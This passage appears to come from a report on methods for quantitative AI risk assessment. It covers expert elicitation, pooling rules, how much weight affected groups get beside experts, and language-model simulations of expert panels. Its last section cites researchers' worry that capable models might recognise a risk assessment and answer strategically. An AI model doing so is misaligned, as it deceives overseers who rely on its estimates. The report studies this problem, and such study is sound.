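Cooke is an author of most of the favourable tests. Others can check the public data, but his critics still have reasons for caution. Economists who combine forecasts have often found that a simple average is hard to beat, because weights estimated from limited data add their own errors. Hanea, McBride and colleagues write in *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements* that the best way to aggregate judgements is still in dispute.

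Part of the dispute is about what makes a good forecaster. Clemen also asked whether the classical model encourages experts to be honest on each question, since it scores their answers as a set. Cooke replied with two imaginary forecasters who predict rain on 1,000 days. Both use probabilities from 5 to 95 percent, each equally often. For the first, it rains as often as forecast, so it rains on 35 percent of the days given a 35 percent chance. For the second, it never rains on days with a forecast below 50 percent and always rains on days above. The Brier score, which rates each day's forecast separately, is 0.17 for the first and 0.08 for the second, and lower is better. Cooke considers this a fault in such scores because the second forecaster's probabilities are wildly inaccurate, but someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella would do better with the second.

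A provider faces the same choice. If it needs to know which of two safeguards will work, it wants an expert who can tell effective safeguards from ineffective ones. If it plans to compare a probability with a fixed limit, calibration matters more, because the probability itself has to be accurate.

### What could serve as seed questions for AI risk?

Cooke and his co-authors advise analysts to describe the experiment they would run if they could, then look for a similar one that somebody has already run but not published. For the ransomware model, this approach might produce questions like these:

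| Factor | Possible seed question | Who has the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | How many ransomware groups will name a new victim online next quarter? | Analysts who monitor the groups' websites |
| Attempts per attacker | How many malicious emails did one filtering service block last month? | The company that runs the service |
| Chance of success | What share of staff entered a password in a recent simulated attack? | The firm that ran the exercise |
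| Damage per success | What was the median claim by small firms last year? | An insurer with unpublished figures |

Questions about uplift are harder to find, but trials can supply them before their results are published, as the laboratory trial with novices could have done. The classical model has already been used in a nearby field. Cooke's *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment* (2022) lists a 2012 study of information security risks.

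Ten questions about AI may provide less information about an expert's calibration than ten about food poisoning. The calibration test treats the answers as independent, but one mistaken belief can cause errors in several of them, as with the four AI benchmarks in the 2022 tournament. An analyst can reduce the problem by taking questions from different parts of the scenario, with no more than one or two about benchmark scores.

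Seed questions add only modestly to the work of an elicitation. Murray and colleagues say that a single risk model can take up to a month of part-time work from people with a rare combination of expertise. Their models often have tens of factors, each estimated at around five levels of AI capability. A model with 20 factors would need 100 estimates, so ten seed questions would add a tenth. More of the added work falls on the analyst. Hanea and Nane, in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, call the method "fairly demanding", and Cooke and his co-authors consider qualified analysts the hardest thing to find. Murray and colleagues give their experts calibration exercises but don't use the results as weights.

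### Does skill on seed questions carry over?

An expert who estimates last year's ransomware insurance claims well will plausibly estimate next year's well too, because both tasks draw on much the same knowledge, even if AI changes the trend.

For an engineered pandemic, however, the seed questions would have to concern laboratory skills, past outbreaks or orders for synthetic DNA, while the most important estimate might be how many people want to cause a pandemic. A virologist could answer all the seed questions well and know nothing useful about that. The 2022 tournament gives further reason to doubt that seed questions would identify the best experts here, because it found no link between participants' short-run accuracy and their long-run beliefs.

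Cooke and his co-authors concede that if some experts did better on the seed questions because of the circumstances in which they answered them, the results might not extend to the questions a study is about. Their shuffling test makes that explanation unlikely, but it used only questions with known answers, so it can't show that experts who do well on such questions are also good at estimating the chance of something that has never happened.

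Seed questions are also too few to test very small probabilities. With a dozen, analysts can roughly check whether the truth falls outside an expert's 90 percent range about one time in ten, but not whether an event the expert rates at 1 in 10,000 is really a 1 in 1,000 event.

A provider could use performance weights for the factors that resemble its seed questions and equal weights for the rest. In the pandemic scenario, it would weight experts by performance when combining their estimates of how many novices complete a laboratory task, but weight them equally on how many people would try. This method is more complex, and the provider could no longer take every factor from one expert at a time. It should therefore also calculate the result with equal weights throughout, to see whether the mixed weights change it.

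### Choosing the panel is a form of weighting

An organiser who selects a panel has already given everyone left off it a weight of zero. Cooke and his co-authors note that people naturally feel that experts who pass a selection process should count equally. Equal weighting seems fair to the people on the panel, but it makes the choice of panel more important.

If the specialist who said 1 percent brings in two colleagues from the same team who agree, the original three answers become 1, 1, 1, 5 and 40 percent. The arithmetic mean falls to 9.6 percent, the median falls to 1 percent, and the geometric mean of the odds gives 3.1 percent. All three results are below the limit, although the colleagues may have read the same reports and added no information.

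An expert's field can have as large an effect. If security engineers on average put a risk at 12 percent and criminologists put it at 3 percent, the mean will be 10.2 percent for a panel of eight engineers and two criminologists, but 4.8 percent for a panel of two engineers and eight criminologists. In forecasts of the laboratory trial, the virologists' median for novices with language models was more than twice the superforecasters', so whoever chose the mix of the panel had considerable influence over the overall median.

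An expert's employer matters because a provider's own staff have seen unpublished test results but also gain from a release. Excluding them would lose information, but outsiders would find it hard to trust a panel made up only of staff. Murray and colleagues' remark about rare expertise suggests this problem will be common, since many of the people who know both AI and a given danger probably work, or used to work, for a few companies and institutes.

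Seniority can influence a discussion in ways that are hard to see. A department head may have a better overview of ransomware than the technician who cleans up after attacks, but the technician has seen this month's attacks. In a discussion, the technician may defer to the department head. The IDEA protocol collects answers privately first, which leaves a record of what the technician thought beforehand.

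When experts decline to take part, this also changes the weight each view gets, and no scoring method can restore the missing views. An organiser can at least average within each field or employer first and then across them, so that three colleagues from one team count once. Choosing the groups is a judgement, so it is better made before the answers arrive.

Cooke's practice of removing experts one at a time and recalculating is an easy way to check how much the result depends on any one of them. In the original example, removing the specialist who said 40 percent lowers the arithmetic mean from 15.3 to 3 percent, so the provider's decision under that rule depends on whether that specialist was invited.

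### Should the provider pool at all?

Granger Morgan, an engineer who has long worked on expert elicitation, argued in 2014 for reporting each expert's distribution rather than one pooled figure. On the ransomware panel, two specialists think the risk is small and one thinks it is large, so the average of 15.3 percent matches nobody's view. A reader who sees only that average can't distinguish this panel from one on which everybody said 15 percent. The third specialist may have given a high estimate because they expect AI agents to run whole campaigns without human help. If so, the panel disagrees about how the attacks would work, and the average doesn't correspond to a scenario that any of them expects.

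Separate answers also make it easier to find out who is right. The provider might find that the three experts agree on the number of gangs and the damage per attack, and differ only on the number of attempts. It could then test whether its model can run an attack unattended. Murray and colleagues likewise suggest using their risk models to find the disagreements that most affect the result.

A provider must either release the model or not, even when its experts disagree. Touzet and colleagues describe one possible system in which regulators compare the output of developers' risk models with limits set in advance. Three experts' curves can't be compared with one limit without a rule for doing so. If nobody has stated the rule, a manager who reads all three will probably give most weight to the expert who seems most sensible, who may well be the one who favours release. This also combines the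 experts' answers, but in a way that outsiders can't see.

Decision rules that seem to avoid pooling still pool the experts' answers. If an odd number of experts vote on whether the risk exceeds 10 percent, the majority gives the same result as checking whether their median estimate does. If the provider stops whenever any expert's estimate exceeds the limit, it is using the highest estimate, and the rule becomes stricter as the provider invites more experts. If it wants to minimise expected losses and trusts the experts equally, it is using the arithmetic mean. For a campaign that would cost €100 million, the three specialists expect losses of €1 million, €5 million and €40 million, which average €15.3 million, or 15.3 percent of the total.

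A provider can follow Morgan's advice and still reach a decision if it publishes the individual distributions, without names if necessary, and applies a rule it fixed before asking the experts. For severe harms the arithmetic mean seems the best default, because it follows from caring about expected losses and doesn't let a majority or one confident optimist cancel a serious warning. But one careless or strategic answer can block a release, so the provider should require each panellist to give reasons and let the others challenge them. It should also report the results under the median and log-odds rules. If those fall on the other side of the limit, as they do here, the AI Office would know to ask about the expert who said 40 percent.

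## What weight affected groups' judgements should carry beside experts'

In late 2025, 272 specialists in AI risk judged that AI users and the general public were the groups most vulnerable to 24 risks, ranging from discrimination to weapons. They held the developers of general-purpose models most responsible for reducing those risks, along with governments, regulators and standards bodies. Panel members needed at least two years of relevant professional experience or three substantial research contributions, so they were largely estimating harm to other people. A provider that has findings from both a panel like this and a consultation with affected groups needs to know what to do when the two disagree.

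### The 272-expert Delphi study

The panel took part in a three-round Delphi study that ran from September to November 2025 (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*). The experts could add reasons for their ratings.

For each risk, participants divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how severe they expected the harm to be over the next five years. They did this once for a "business as usual" future, in which organisations and governments add no new safeguards specific to AI, and once for a "pragmatic mitigations" future, in which organisations and governments make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The scale covered ten kinds of harm: physical harm, damage to infrastructure, damage to property, financial loss, environmental damage, toxic content, unequal treatment, and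 harm to human rights, democratic norms and privacy. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

Under business as usual, the panel's average probability of catastrophe was at least 10 percent for 18 of the 24 risks. The highest figures were 21.5 percent for AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design, and 21 percent for people using AI for weapons and cyberattacks. With pragmatic mitigations, both fell to about 12 percent. Environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the concentration of power also stayed above 10 percent, and no risk fell below 5 percent.

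Saeri and colleagues warn against using these results to calculate the chance of at least one catastrophe, because the outcomes are probably correlated and they never asked about the combined probability. If 18 catastrophes each had a 10 percent chance and were independent, that chance would be 85 percent. They describe the figures as averages of what panellists believe, which may not match real frequencies, and the 10 percent line as only a reference level. Small changes to the severity scale could move a risk across that line. A different sample of experts could too, since the average for false information was 12.8 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 8.9 to 18.1 percent.

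The description of pragmatic mitigations was deliberately brief, so one expert may have imagined voluntary testing and another strict licensing. The fall from 21.5 to 12 percent therefore doesn't measure the effect of any particular policy.

The researchers recruited panellists from a database of experts, referrals, professional networks and a public self-nomination form. Of the 826 people they invited from the database and referrals, 163 completed the survey. About 109 of the 272 panellists therefore came through the other two channels, and the researchers acknowledge that people who nominate themselves may be more worried than their colleagues. All three rounds were completed by 214 panellists, a loss of 21 percent. The 2022 forecasting tournament lost 51 percent of its specialists, though it lasted longer and demanded more work.

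Among panellists who gave their region, 79 percent came from North America or Europe and only two came from Africa. Nine panellists worked for a frontier AI company. Panellists rated severity only for risks in which they claimed expertise, and the number who did so ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. People tend to specialise in risks that worry them, which may have raised the estimates.

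When the whole panel chose their top three concerns from all 24 risks, the order changed. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8 percent of experts. Overreliance on AI came eighth, although it ranked 20th by severity. So even among experts, priorities depend on who answers and what the organisers ask.

### Deaths, money and rights on one scale

The severity scale also required value judgements. Its fourth level, "severe", includes an event that kills several hundred thousand people, a $200 million loss, and a privacy breach affecting more than a million people. The catastrophic level starts at a million deaths or a $100 billion loss, which equates one death with $100,000. Panellists who value a life at far more than that cannot express this view on the scale.

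Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the levels may not be equivalent across kinds of harm. They suggest that permanent authoritarian rule, which they class with a million deaths, might belong with more than 100 million deaths. In pilot tests, they raised the lower bound for a catastrophic financial loss from $10 billion to $100 billion, because some risks already cause more than $10 billion in damage a year. That change left a $50 billion loss outside every level. A risk can therefore exceed the 10 percent threshold because panellists think serious harm is likely, or because the scale sets a low bar for that kind of harm.

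An invented example shows how much such choices matter. In a hospital scenario, ransomware shuts down hospitals across a country. The shutdown has a 2 percent chance of happening in a given year and would cause 200 deaths and €5 billion in losses. In a voter scenario, local councils rely on a faulty model that removes 400,000 eligible people from the electoral register just before a vote. This error has a 5 percent chance of happening and would cost €1 billion.

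Multiplying by the probabilities gives an expected yearly toll of 4 deaths and €100 million for the hospital scenario, and 20,000 lost votes and €50 million for the voter scenario. To compare the totals, someone has to decide how much a death and a lost vote are each worth in euros.

| Weight of a death | Weight of a lost vote | Hospital scenario | Voter scenario | Ranked worse |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
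| €10 million | €1,000 | €140 million | €70 million | Hospital |
| €10 million | €10,000 | €140 million | €250 million | Voter |
| €50 million | €10,000 | €300 million | €250 million | Hospital |

The order changes twice although both probabilities stay the same. If a death is valued at €10 million, the voter scenario is worse whenever a lost vote is valued at more than €4,500. Neither a cybersecurity specialist nor an elections expert can show that €4,500 is too high or too low. *Understanding Risk*, a 1996 report by the US National Research Council, similarly argues that no amount of analysis can determine whether losing one more wetland matters more than losing ten jobs.

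A randomly selected citizens' panel has a better claim to set the weights, but its members will disagree too, so the provider should show how the ranking changes under several sets of weights. Some people will refuse to put a monetary value on a vote. To respect this view, the provider can set a separate limit for each kind of harm and treat a scenario's risk as unacceptable if it exceeds any limit. This avoids trading votes against money, though someone still has to set the limit for lost votes.

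### Where experts and the public differ

Surveys that ask the public and experts the same questions show how far their concerns differ. Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) surveyed 5,410 US adults in August 2024. It also surveyed more than 1,000 AI experts, whom *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) describes as US residents who had written AI publications. The percentages below are for people who said they were extremely or very concerned.

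| Concern | Experts | Public |
|---|---:|---:|
| People getting inaccurate information from AI | 70% | 66% |
| Bias in AI decisions | 55% | 55% |
| Loss of human connection | 37% | 57% |
| Loss of jobs | 25% | 56% |

Of these four concerns, inaccurate information came first for both groups. Experts put bias 30 points ahead of job losses, while the public put the two about level. The public was also more worried than experts about data misuse and about people using AI to impersonate others, though most experts were highly concerned about both. A provider that used the experts' answers to decide which scenarios to write first would probably leave job losses until last, but the public's answers would give it little reason to do so.

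The Delphi panel's specialists in inequality and unemployment seem to share much of the public's concern about work, since they rated it one of the five risks that stayed above 10 percent even with mitigations. Pew's experts, who were calmer than the public, had published on AI, but many of them may know little about labour markets. The two results aren't directly comparable, because Pew asked how concerned people were and the Delphi study asked about probability and severity. Still, a provider may get very different answers about jobs from machine-learning researchers than from labour economists.

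Personal circumstances may explain some of the difference. In Pew Research Center's survey, 76 percent of experts thought AI was more likely to benefit than harm them personally, compared with 24 percent of the public. Among experts, 60 percent of those at universities had little or no confidence that companies would develop and use AI responsibly, but only 39 percent of those at private companies did. Male experts were also more likely than female experts to expect a personal benefit (81 versus 64 percent). These differences do not show which group is right, but they are a reason to doubt that experts' concerns reflect technical knowledge alone.

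Members of the public don't all rank their concerns in the same order either. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* also summarises a 2023 survey of 122 people in Germany, who thought threats to careers were unlikely and ranked cybersecurity as their most critical concern when risk and likelihood were considered together. The sample is too small to represent the country, but the results are a reason not to assume that Americans' answers hold for Europe.

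Affected groups and experts can disagree about facts as well as values. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) cites a study in which US voters considered risks to society more likely and more harmful than AI experts did. The disagreement about likelihood is factual, so a provider can't resolve it by treating the public's answers as statements of values.

### Experts supply probabilities and the public supplies values

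Suppose an association of dialysis patients fears that criminals will use an AI model to shut down a city's waterworks. Dialysis machines clean the blood of people whose kidneys have failed. Most patients need about three sessions a week, and each session uses more than a hundred litres of purified water. Specialists in industrial control systems put the chance of such an attack at 1 in 1,000 a year. They expect five deaths if it happens, because most patients could use a clinic in the next town. The expected toll is therefore 0.005 deaths a year, and the model's provider leaves the scenario off its list.

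One way to handle the disagreement is to let experts estimate the probability and physical consequences while the public decides how much each consequence matters. The patients then couldn't raise the probability to 10 percent out of fear, but they could say that deaths among people who depend on a machine should count double, which would raise the weighted toll to 0.01.

This arrangement resembles the distinction US agencies have long drawn between risk assessment (understanding a danger) and risk management (deciding what to do about it). The National Academies consider the distinction useful for protecting scientific work from political pressure. Companies need similar protection, because a manager who wants to release a model shouldn't be able to lower the estimated probability of harm by pointing to the model's benefits.

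But experts' factual work often contains value judgements. Between 1950 and 1970, accidental deaths in US coal mines fell per million tons of coal but rose slightly per thousand miners. National Academies researchers use this example to show that the choice of measure can make the same industry look safer or more dangerous. A provider could likewise report fewer serious cyberattacks per million users while the total number rises. Counting lost years of life instead of deaths would give less weight to an elderly dialysis patient's death than to a young one's, though this choice might appear in a table of results as a technical detail.

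Experts also answer questions of value when organisers ask them. Saeri and colleagues think their panel's disagreements about who is vulnerable are largely factual, but that its disagreements about who is responsible are largely normative, so more data wouldn't settle them.

The more serious problem is that if the provider asks the dialysis patients only about values, it will never learn what they know about the water supply. They know, and the specialists don't, that the clinic in the next town gets its water from the same waterworks and has a tank that would last one day. With that information, the specialists might expect 60 deaths instead of five. The expected toll would then be 0.06 deaths a year, twelve times their original figure, with the same probability of an attack.

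British officials made this kind of mistake after Chernobyl. They told sheep farmers in Cumbria that contamination would affect their lambs for only a few weeks, because scientists assumed the soil would quickly trap the radioactive caesium. According to the National Academies, that assumption apparently came from the clay soils of southern England. Cumbria's acidic, peaty soils left the caesium available to the grass, and the problem lasted much longer. Officials also advised farmers to keep their lambs out of the valleys, which the farmers couldn't do because the fields had no fences. If officials had asked the farmers, they would have caught at least the second error.

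### Experts and affected people deliberate together

*Understanding Risk* recommends that scientists, officials and affected people work together from the beginning in an "analytic-deliberative process". Analysis uses systematic, repeatable methods to answer factual questions. Deliberation uses discussion and persuasion to decide which questions to ask, which assumptions are reasonable and what the answers mean. Each affects the other, so the participants may go back and forth between them several times before anyone makes a decision.

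In the dialysis case, the patients would explain the shared water supply before the specialists estimated the number of deaths. The specialists might explain that operators can run the pumps by hand if the computers fail. Some patients might then worry less, and the specialists would have to ask how many trained operators work at night. The group could still disagree about the probability. A figure halfway between the patients' 10 percent and the specialists' 0.1 percent would have no factual basis, so the process needs a rule for disagreements that remain after discussion.

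One option is to make a provisional decision and collect better data. In 1992 and 1993, the US Environmental Protection Agency invited interested groups to negotiate limits on by-products of the chemicals that disinfect drinking water. The negotiators lacked data on the quality of untreated water, so they proposed a provisional limit, a rule requiring large suppliers to collect the data, and a review of the limit a few years later. The patients and the provider could similarly agree on temporary safeguards while waterworks record attempted intrusions.

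The timing of consultation also affects whether people trust it. In East Liverpool, Ohio, test burns meant to reduce uncertainty about a hazardous-waste incinerator only increased the controversy. Residents feared that by the time the results arrived, the owners would have invested too much for the government to refuse permission. A provider that first consults affected people in the week before a release gives them the same reason for distrust, because it has already paid to train the model.

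Joint deliberation is slow and expensive. The National Academies discuss the worry that involving affected people in technical debates might cause delay and confusion, and they think extensive participation is warranted only occasionally. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 about three weeks apart, which would have left little time for separate deliberation on each model. A provider could hold a longer deliberation once a year on scenarios and assumptions, then apply the results to each release. The National Academies allow such a general procedure for routine decisions if organisers involve affected people in designing it and review it periodically.

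The evidence that deliberation improves the science is also weaker than the democratic case for it. Bradbury (1998), in *Expanding the Rationale for Analysis and Deliberation*, agrees with a critic that the 1996 report didn't fully explain how involving citizens produces better science. The Cumbrian case shows how local knowledge can correct an assumption, but it doesn't show how often this happens or how often a persuasive participant makes an estimate worse.

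### Affected groups can require an analysis

A provider could let affected groups add scenarios to the list it analyses but leave the probabilities to experts. A dialysis association, for example, could submit a short account of how an AI model might help someone disable a waterworks and whom this would harm. The provider would have to analyse the scenario and publish a reply, leaving out details useful to attackers. Experts could still conclude that the chance is 1 in 1,000, but they couldn't skip the analysis just because they thought the scenario improbable.

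The 1996 report supports part of this proposal, since it holds that affected people have a right to influence which questions analysts examine. It also shows what can happen when they lack this influence. The US government spent billions of dollars studying whether radioactive material might leak from a proposed waste repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. Many opponents were asking questions that more precise leakage estimates couldn't answer, including whether the country needed a permanent repository yet and whether it was fair to put one in a state that had no nuclear power plants and already hosted the nation's nuclear test site.

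A right to an analysis is especially suited to fears of improbable harm, because severe consequences can make a low probability important. It also provides a check on specialists' estimates that would otherwise be missing. The provider loses a few days of analysts' time if the association is wrong about the waterworks, but if the association is right, the provider learns about the shared water supply before an attack reveals it.

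The provider would need to limit the number of requests. It could accept scenarios only from recognised associations or groups that collect, say, 1,000 signatures, and require each submission to describe a path from the model to the harm. However, a signature requirement favours people who already have an organisation. Cleaners on temporary contracts may be more exposed than dialysis patients and have nobody to write the submission. The National Academies recognise that some participants need money or technical help. A small fund for this would make the right to submit scenarios depend less on a group's resources.

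A provider might also satisfy the rule with a hasty analysis that rates the probability "very low". To prevent this, the provider should show the association the assumptions behind its estimate and give it a chance to correct them before the analysis is finished. The association could also name its own specialist to review the figures. Some harms, such as a loss of trust in public institutions, may be impossible to estimate usefully. The National Academies advise analysts to discuss such harms anyway, so that readers don't take an omission to mean zero risk.

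The rule gives specialists the final say on probability, but they can be badly wrong, as the virologists were about how many novices would succeed in the laboratory. A group that still rejects an estimate should be able to ask for a test. For the waterworks, independent testers could give the model a replica of the control system and see how far it gets. If it succeeds easily, the specialists should reconsider their estimate of 1 in 1,000, and if it repeatedly fails, the patients have better evidence than a specialist's assurance for lowering their own.

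The Code gives affected groups no right to demand an analysis, but a provider could adopt the rule voluntarily. The rule seems the best of the three approaches as a minimum, because it uses affected people's knowledge without asking analysts to turn fear into a probability. Joint deliberation is worth the extra cost when an estimate depends heavily on local conditions, as it does for the clinics. The provider still needs a representative panel to set the weights on deaths, money and votes.

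## Whether language models can stand in for human panels

A detailed risk model needs more estimates than most specialists have time to give. In a project led by SaferAI, Murray, Quarks and colleagues built nine risk models of AI-assisted cyberattacks (*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, 2025). For the model of ransomware attacks on small firms, each expert had to estimate ten factors at five levels of AI capability, with a range and reasons for each of the 50 estimates. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part. For the other eight risk models, they used simulated experts, meaning a language model answering in the role of a specialist.

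Simulated panels are fast and cheap. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, put the usual length of a three-round Delphi study at three to four months. They repeated the ransomware elicitation with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 in 11 minutes, for about $11. (Fritz is also an author of the SaferAI report, so the two studies are not fully independent.)

Analysts need so many estimates partly because they divide the risk finely. One reader of *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, an online post about the SaferAI project, asked in a comment whether such narrow questions give more accurate results than asking experts directly for the yearly risk. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants in a workshop of 22 specialists also doubted that extra detail is worthwhile when the data are poor. A provider that can manage with ten estimates may not need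 simulated experts.

### How a simulated Delphi study works

Lorenz and Fritz use five personas for cybersecurity: a defender who monitors networks, an engineer who takes malware apart, an AI security researcher, an intelligence analyst and a compliance officer. All five run on the same language model, with different instructions. The procedure has four steps:

1. Each persona receives the question and the evidence, such as a description of the attack and figures for a world without AI.
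2. Each gives an estimate and written reasons, without seeing the others' answers.
3. The language model, now in the role of mediator, summarises the estimates and the main arguments without naming who gave them.
4. Each persona revises or confirms its estimate, and the researchers average the results.

Researchers can rerun a simulated panel as often as they like, removing one piece of evidence to see how much the estimate depends on it, or adding new evidence without reconvening anyone. When Lorenz and Fritz gave a simulated panel on melting ice sheets some measurements from after 2018, its median forecasts of sea-level rise fell by 11 to 28 percent. They do not claim that this was the right amount.

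### Testing estimates that have no known answer

Nobody knows how many ransomware gangs a future AI model will attract, so a panel's estimate can't be checked against a correct answer. Lorenz and Fritz instead check whether the panel fails tests that any reliable estimator should pass. The panel should do well on similar questions with known answers, and its estimates should improve when it gets relevant evidence. They treat agreement with human experts only as further support, because the experts may be wrong too.

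The known answers came from three benchmarks that measure how well AI agents carry out security tasks, such as exploiting flaws in software. The researchers hid one score, showed the panel the other scores and descriptions of the agents, and asked for the missing score. For GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, the correlations between predicted and actual scores ranged from 0.87 to 0.95 in the first version of the paper, from February 2026, and from 0.91 to 0.98 in the revised version. A correlation of 1 would mean that the predictions and results fall exactly on a straight line.

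The models might have memorised the scores on Cybench, the oldest of the three benchmarks. To check, Lorenz and Fritz asked the models for these scores without supplying any other results. GPT-5.1 was off by 18.9 percentage points on average and Opus 4.1 by 13.4, compared with 4.5 and 4.9 points in the full procedure. Memorisation alone therefore doesn't explain the accuracy.

Withholding the names of the agents and the benchmark lowered the correlation on Cybench from above 0.85 to around zero or below in the February version. This drop is only weak evidence against the models, because a list of anonymous scores gives almost no information about the missing one. Always guessing the average of the remaining scores would produce a correlation of exactly −1, since hiding a high score lowers that average and hiding a low one raises it. On BountyBench, where each agent has scores on three kinds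 of task, the anonymous scores contain more of a pattern, and the correlation stayed at about 0.82.

The panels did worse at stating their uncertainty, with ranges that contained the true score in only 39 to 80 percent of cases. These narrow ranges matter more than the high correlations to a provider setting a safety margin.

Predicting a benchmark score is also much easier than predicting harm. One persona reasoned that GPT-4o was weaker than an agent that scored 38 percent and stronger than one that scored 22.5 percent, so it guessed about 30 percent. A panel asked about ransomware damage has no list of similar AI models and the damage each one caused. Benchmark tasks stay the same when a better model arrives, but insurers, police and criminals change what they do. The number of attacks also has no upper limit comparable to the 100 percent maximum on a test. Finally, estimates can correlate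 highly with actual outcomes even if they are all three times too high, which would be a serious error in a forecast of losses.

### Where simulated and human experts differ

SaferAI simulated experts using five personas on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and compared their estimates with those of the nine human specialists on the ransomware model. For probabilities, such as the chance that an attacker gets into a network, the simulated estimates were within 6 percent of the human ones on average. For quantities, such as the number of attackers, they were often lower, by up to 70 percent. These differences compound when the risk model multiplies its factors, and the human estimates implied a much larger increase in total risk, in some cases more than ten times as large.

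Murray and colleagues also found that the personas disagreed less than the people did and gave less weight to extreme outcomes. The personas were also sometimes inconsistent. They had been told that an AI able to do a harder task could also do all the easier ones, yet they sometimes expected such an AI to help attackers less than one that could do only the easier tasks.

Narrow ranges can make AI appear to reduce risk. For espionage by states and for ransomware against large firms, the simulated estimates implied lower losses with the best AI of 2025 than with no AI. The written reasons included the possibility that unreliable tools might hinder skilled attackers, but the researchers also blame ranges that were narrower and more symmetrical than those in the baseline. For example, an attack without AI might cost €1 million nine times out of ten and €21 million the tenth time, for an average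 of €3 million. If a persona raises the typical cost to €1.5 million but leaves out the rare disaster, the average falls by half.

Lorenz and Fritz repeated the same ransomware elicitation with their own panels and found the same split between probabilities and quantities, but the direction of the error depended on the language model. Here are the median estimates for the most capable AI in the study, plus the total number of attempts, calculated by multiplication.

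| Factor | Without AI | Human experts | GPT-5.1 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Attackers | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attempts per attacker each year | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |
| Total attempts each year | 2,000 | 12,000 | 8,370 | 157,500 |

A provider that chose Opus 4.1 would expect about 19 times as many attempts as one that chose GPT-5.1. Both panels' reasons included the same limits on growth, such as law enforcement and a saturated market, so they don't explain the gap. A provider also can't correct for it with a fixed multiplier, because GPT-5.1's estimate was below the human experts' and Opus 4.1's was far above it.

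In another comparison, two human panels had estimated how often attackers would succeed in developing malware with AI's help. GPT-5.1's estimates differed from the first panel's by 5 percentage points on average, while the two human panels differed from each other by 16.6. Lorenz and Fritz present this as encouraging, but on one task the language models estimated 51 to 61 percent, while the human panels estimated 30 to 39 percent. The averages also imply that GPT-5.1 differed from the second panel by at least 11.6 points on average, and nobody knows which panel was closer to the truth.

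The third comparison used the ice-sheet study. For 2050, under strong warming, both language models forecast about 65 millimetres of sea-level rise from melting ice, roughly half the human median of 120. Across all three studies, the simulated panels' forecasts were close to people's when the questions stayed near known baselines, and diverged when they required more extrapolation. Providers most need help with questions that require extrapolation, because they are assessing models more capable than any that criminals have used.

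### A gap that came from the wording

One large difference between the human and simulated panels came from their starting figures for the average ransom. The ransomware briefing listed an average payment of $550,000 among victims who pay, and a 30 percent chance that a victim pays. The question asked for the average ransom across all successful attacks. The human experts started from $550,000, while four of the five personas in each simulated panel multiplied the two figures and started from $165,000. When Lorenz and Fritz specified that they wanted the amount among victims who pay, every persona's estimate for the least capable AI was within 6 percent of $550,000.

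The personas had arguably followed the question as written. An analyst who used the human experts' answer as an average over all attacks would have overstated the ransom more than threefold. Simulated panels are therefore useful for testing questions before sending them to busy specialists, regardless of how good the panels' own estimates are.

The case also showed a weakness in the revision step. One Opus 4.1 persona had read the question as the researchers intended and answered $575,000. After the mediator's summary described an unusually high estimate, that persona cut its figure to $275,000 on the grounds that its first answer was an outlier. The multiplication did not appear in Opus 4.1's written reasons, only in the longer reasoning the model produced before answering. An auditor with only the written reasons would have missed the misunderstanding.

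### Are five personas five experts?

Five personas on one language model are likely to share its mistakes because they draw on the same training, whereas five people who have worked in different jobs have seen different attacks. In Lorenz and Fritz's ransomware panels, personas on the same language model differed by 2.4 percentage points in the first round, while the same persona on different language models differed by 4.8. After the mediator's summary, the gap between personas shrank to 0.5 points, but the gap between language models was still 4.4. In the malware comparison, replacing the five specialists with five identical "superforecasters" changed the average by only 2 or 3 points.

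Adding personas does little to solve this. If all personas have errors of the same typical size, and the errors of any two have correlation ρ, then averaging k personas is as accurate as averaging k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.8, five personas are equivalent to about 1.2 independent experts, and a hundred are equivalent to about 1.25. A provider that reports a narrow range because its hundred personas agree would badly overstate its confidence.

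Human experts also read the same reports and share mistakes, so their errors aren't independent either. But an organiser can recruit people from other fields and employers, whereas giving a model's persona a new job title adds no new experience. Using language models from several companies helps more than changing personas. Lorenz and Fritz recommend treating the differences between models, and the spread in the first round, as better signs of uncertainty than the spread at the end. The differences between models may still understate the uncertainty, because companies train on much of the same text.

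### Is agreement with experts only imitation?

A language model trained on thousands of security reports may have learned what experts tend to say about ransomware without learning much about ransomware itself. Its estimates would then match a human panel's even when the panel was wrong. For example, a perfect simulation of the virologists who forecast the laboratory trial would have overestimated the novices' success by as much as they did.

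The benchmark tests partly answer this objection, since they compare estimates with results rather than opinions. The ransomware study also appeared after both language models' training data ended, so the models can't have copied its answers. But they could still have learned the general views behind those answers. Better evidence would come from giving a simulated panel and a human panel the same seed questions about ransomware itself, based on data such as unpublished insurance claims.

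Defenders can also argue that imitation is useful when the alternative is to leave a factor blank or let one employee guess. This argument is persuasive for a first draft. Murray and colleagues similarly consider their own results useful for comparing and prioritising risks, but not for making decisions without further validation. A provider could run a simulated panel on all the factors, find the few that most affect the total, and have its human experts estimate those. The experts should also estimate all the quantities, even those that seem to matter little, because the simulated panels were least reliable on quantities and might hide a factor's importance.

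### A provider's model judging the provider's risk

If Anthropic used Claude to estimate the danger from Claude, or OpenAI did the same with GPT, the company would have trained both the model being assessed and the model assessing it. Jackson and colleagues call this problem "epistemic circularity". The estimates reflect the training data and later refinement, which may include the company's own optimistic statements about its safeguards. The researchers also worry that more capable models might recognise a risk assessment and answer strategically. The problem can arise without deliberate deception, since a model that overlooks a way to misuse its abilities may miss it both when tested and when estimating the risk.

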